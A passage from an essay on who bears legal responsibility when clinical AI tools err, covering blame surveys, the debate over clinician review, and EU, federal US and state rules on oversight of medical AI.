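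Doctors may also be blamed for rejecting an AI recommendation. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged hypothetical cases where AI recommended a departure from standard care. When the patient was harmed, doctors who rejected the recommendation and gave standard care were no safer from blame than those who followed it. Survey respondents aren't a jury, though, and hadn't heard expert witnesses explain what standard care is.

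Nurses seem to understand that they could be held responsible for either accepting or dismissing an AI recommendation. *Community Health Nurses’ Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada* (Betkus, Banner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 228 nurses. Of the 202 who answered the questions on accountability, 77.7% were concerned about their professional accountability if they accepted a wrong recommendation, and 73.8% if they dismissed a correct one.

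AI also changes the evidence. Before the software existed, a lawyer had to argue that the doctor should have suspected cancer. Now the record may contain a dated AI warning that she saw and rejected. Her best protection is a specific note, such as "purely cystic, no solid part, rescan in a year", because it gives a court reasons it can assess.

Developers and hospitals can be sued as well as clinicians. A developer may be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a failure to warn that the tool is unproven in certain patients. A hospital may be negligent if it uses a tool without checking that it suits its patients, neglects updates, or keeps using a tool that performs badly. But a vendor may use its contract to disclaim liability or require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses, so the committee's lawyers should look for such clauses before anyone signs.

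In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), participants held the hospital more responsible for an injury from medical care when AI was involved than when a doctor had acted alone. They also said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. The reaction was milder when the doctor had worked interactively with the AI.

Injured patients may not do what people say they would do after reading about an injury. Even so, the result gives hospitals a reason to involve a doctor regardless of how many errors the doctor catches, because even an ineffective review could reduce the hospital's share of the blame.

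### Does "clinician in the loop" move the burden onto doctors?

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that a clinician review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, an approach medicine borrowed from engineering. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in the BMJ that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, because it assumes that people who are already short of time can look after patients and also reliably find the errors of software whose workings they can't see. Some physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted replies, which is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

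Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue, in a viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce clinician review to cursory approval. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that clinicians remain exposed to legal liability that device makers often disclaim. In Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, a consultant to device makers calls clinician review "a crutch for manufacturers to defer risk" onto users.

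That is a striking admission from someone who advises the industry, but he also has something to sell. Hardian suggests that some AI could work in the background, as with its client Oxipit, whose software reports normal chest X-rays by itself while a person audits a sample. Hardian also wants manufacturers to gather stronger evidence and then claim that clinicians can rely on their outputs directly, which it says Skin Analytics has shown to be possible. A manufacturer that makes this claim has at least taken on the burden of proving it, but the claim would be dangerous without the evidence.

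The opposing case starts from the claim in *Ethics of AI in Medicine* that responsibility usually depends on how much control someone had over an outcome and whether they could have foreseen it. The treating clinician takes responsibility for the patient and has to use AI with the same care as a drug or a device. The exception is a fault in the technology that she couldn't have foreseen or discovered. There is also a practical reason to hold her responsible, which is that she is often the only person involved who has met the patient, and she would have less reason to look beyond the AI's output if she weren't responsible for the result.

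Patients seem to want a doctor to make the decisions, but not to take all the blame for harm. In *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, an international survey, 92.3% of respondents said the endoscopist should remain responsible for decisions. *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis* asked who should be accountable for a misdiagnosis, and 76% named the hospital, 70% the radiologist and 55% the developer. Doctors may put more of the blame on themselves. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% held the clinician solely responsible for harm involving AI, and nobody held the developer solely responsible.

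A more radical challenge to clinician review comes from *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), which BMJ Future Health published on the same day as Toro-Tobon's article. It points out that AI alone can outperform doctors who use it on complex reasoning tasks. If that held on the wards, overriding the AI would often make care worse, and a doctor's duty might be to leave the output alone. The article acknowledges that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. For example, a written case leaves out details that nobody recorded, such as a patient's catheter.

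The principle of control and foreseeability ends up supporting much of the BMJ argument. A clinician can't inspect the training data, change an update or detect drift by herself, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* observes. That review would make developers responsible for defining a tool's use and testing its updates, hospitals for local evaluation, training and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting outputs in light of the patient in front of them. Applied to some invented failures, the division looks like this:

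| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A nurse gives a large infusion after an alert, despite a visible dialysis catheter | The nurse, and the hospital if its protocol had no exception |
| An update makes the alert miss patients on dialysis, and the vendor tells nobody | The developer |
| A doctor approves a false statement after the hospital gives her 20 minutes to check 40 drafts | Mainly the hospital |
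| A doctor with enough time signs a draft without reading it | The doctor |

In the third case the doctor had 30 seconds per draft. Even a more conscientious doctor might have missed the false statement in that time, though the doctor who signed it is the obvious person to blame. Toro-Tobon and colleagues are most clearly right about cases like this. Their argument is weaker in the fourth case, where nothing stopped the doctor from reading. Clinicians should answer for errors that a careful colleague would have caught with the same time and information, and a hospital that relies on their review should have to show that it gave them the time and information to do it.

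### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to putting that last condition into law. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires developers to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most diagnostic, decision-support and triage tools to count as high-risk. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

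Article 26 applies to the hospital as an institution. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* points out that the Act doesn't regulate the clinician directly and treats her as someone the hospital assigns to oversight. Yet she depends on a system the developer designed and on instructions she can't verify. The word "authority" in the article may help her. If a hospital names a nurse as the overseer of a sepsis tool but doesn't let her decline its recommendations, it would be hard to argue that the hospital has met the requirement.

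These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover. Hospitals may need the time, because only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act in a study for the EU that Dennstädt and colleagues cite.

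US law is more piecemeal. In 2024 the federal health department issued a nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. From May 2025 the rule required hospitals that receive federal health funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It covered hand-written formulas, such as the old equation for kidney function, as well as AI. It did not create a general duty for clinicians to review each output.

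Some states require a clinician's decision or review, but often only in narrow settings. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions about medical necessity for a doctor or another qualified professional. It applies to health plans and insurers deciding whether to cover care, not to a nurse responding to a sepsis alert. Another California law, Assembly Bill 3030, requires hospitals and clinics to include a notice when generative AI wrote a message about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it first. A hospital can therefore comply without any clinical review if it includes the notice and explains how to reach a person.

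Texas's Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows a practitioner to use AI to help with a diagnosis or a choice of treatment if she acts within her licence, tells the patient, and reviews every record created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner is therefore responsible for the review, whereas the European Act makes the hospital responsible for arranging competent oversight. A Texas doctor with 40 drafts to check in 20 minutes has to find more time or leave some of them unsigned.
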